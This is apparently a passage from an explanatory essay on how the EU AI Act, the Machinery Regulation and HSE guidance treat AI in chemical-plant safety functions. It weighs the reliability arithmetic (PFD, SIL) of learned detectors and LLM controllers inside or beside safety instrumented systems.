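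The other high-risk category covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if an outside body has to assess the product. The regulated products include pressure equipment. A learned system inside a device that stops a vessel from exceeding its pressure limit could therefore count as high-risk, including in a refinery.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component and the dates. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for purposes such as convenience, automation or better performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

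| Type of AI system | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Safety components in critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as pressure equipment | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components of machinery | By 2 August 2028, through the Machinery Regulation |

The second half of the definition may cover an LLM that corrects faults. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, points out that this half can cover systems that seem to have nothing to do with safety. A vendor could describe its AI controller as a way to avoid lost production, and argue that its failure endangers nobody because the SIS is there to trip the plant. By the earlier calculation, however, the accident becomes about twenty times as frequent when a function designed for one demand every ten years faces one every month. The definition doesn't settle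 whether that counts as endangering people, and a court may eventually have to decide.

Keeping a human in the loop doesn't change the classification, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's reading of non-binding draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026. The firm also reports that the Commission is watching proposals to widen the infrastructure category to systems that keep infrastructure reliable and running, but thought it too early to amend the list.

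Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendments left it unchanged. The people in charge must be able to override the system's output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". That phrase refers to the AI system, though engineers also use it for the plant. If the operator presses stop at minute 8, the AI controller halts properly but the reactor keeps heating up. A designer who wants the button to protect people has to connect it to a tested shutdown, or at least make clear on the screen that it stops only the software.

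Article 14 is also written for a system that a person decides to stop. An AI controller that reaches its attempt limit stops by itself, and the article doesn't specify whom it should alert or how soon. Article 15 requires robustness and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve it, but doesn't specify either. High-risk systems must also keep automatic logs, which could supply the missing counts of handovers. But the Act doesn't require owners to publish the logs, and nobody has to report an uneventful handover, because it isn't a serious incident.

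AI systems on the market before the dates in the table are exempt until their design changes significantly. Later copies of the same model are also exempt. Replacing the LLM inside an AI controller would probably count as a significant change, so an owner might have a reason to keep an outdated LLM.

### Machinery, major hazards and Britain

Compressors and pumps fall under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027. It requires outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour evolves by itself. The 2026 amendments took machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, so the rules for a compressor trip that uses machine learning are still to come. For an AI controller that only changes the compressor's setpoint, the question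 will again be what its failure would endanger.

A chemical plant outside the high-risk categories still has duties. Whether or not they use AI, EU sites with large quantities of dangerous substances must take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents, and British law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE's older guidance on control systems is in one way more useful here than the AI Act. Its rule against unplanned demands on the protective system, described earlier, means that the reactor's owner has to estimate how often minute 8 will arrive and what share of those occasions will end in a trip. No other rule described here requires those estimates as directly.

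### Should AI ever be inside a safety function?

Opponents of using AI in safety systems have a good argument based on failure data. Engineers can estimate a valve's probability of failure on demand (PFD) because thousands of similar valves have failed at a measurable rate. A learned model fails on particular inputs rather than from wear. Three identical copies will fail on the same inputs, so voting among them adds almost no protection.

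That leaves testing the model as a whole. The rule used for fallbacks in the previous section shows how many demands that would take:

| Claim | Demands needed without a failure | Years for one plant at one demand in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 (PFD below 0.1) | 30 | 300 |
| SIL 2 (PFD below 0.01) | 300 | 3,000 |
| SIL 3 (PFD below 0.001) | 3,000 | 30,000 |

Simulation can supply the demands in an afternoon, but only for hazards that somebody thought to simulate, and an updated model needs new evidence. A pressure sensor, a simple logic unit and a spring-closed valve can perform the safety function with a design that an engineer can check on one page. Analog Devices similarly says that functional safety favours designs simple enough for a reviewer to see that they have no faults.

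The case for allowing AI is strongest where a simple limit on one measurement misses the hazard. At Buncefield, the gauge and the high-level switch both failed to detect the overflow, but people nearby saw the petrol cloud. A camera with a learned detector might have noticed it within a few minutes and closed the pipeline valves. Even if the detector missed one spill in five, a poor rate for a safety device, adding it to a switch that fails one time in ten would cut missed spills from one in ten to one in fifty, provided the two failed independently. It was dark at the time, so one in five may be optimistic, but a rule that excluded such a detector because it uses AI would give up real protection.

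Such a detector only adds a reason to trip, so if it misses the cloud, the switch works or fails exactly as before. But it also causes false trips. A detector that checks the picture once a minute and gives a false alarm once in a million checks will stop the delivery about once every two years. At one false alarm in 100,000 checks, it will do so about five times a year, and staff will soon want to turn it off.

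An AI used inside the safety function to prevent trips needs the power to block them. If a function has a PFD of 0.01 and a model that cancels trips it considers false wrongly cancels one genuine trip in fifty, the PFD rises to about 0.03, and the plant has three times as many accidents from that cause. The same model could prevent trips from outside the function by correcting the fault before the process reaches the limit, and its mistakes would then leave the function intact. I can't see any benefit to the owner of moving it inside that would justify the risk.

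The remaining disagreement is over whether detectors that can only add a trip should get risk reduction credit. Few owners will pay for a detector that gets none, but an owner who gets credit may use it to justify a cheaper valve or less frequent tests, leaving the plant reliant on its least understood part. A reasonable course is to install the detector without credit, record what it catches and misses, and consider a risk reduction factor of ten, the most that IEC 61511 allows for a BPCS layer, once there is enough evidence for it. Graded evidence in the style of TR 5469 would suit this well.

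An LLM with an attempt limit would not be suitable as a safety function, because a safety function has to act every time the plant needs it and the LLM may stop without acting after four proposals. Each time it did so would count as a failure on demand. Even if it resolved nine faults in ten, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) would be 0.1, which just misses safety integrity level (SIL) 1 because that level requires a PFD below 0.1.
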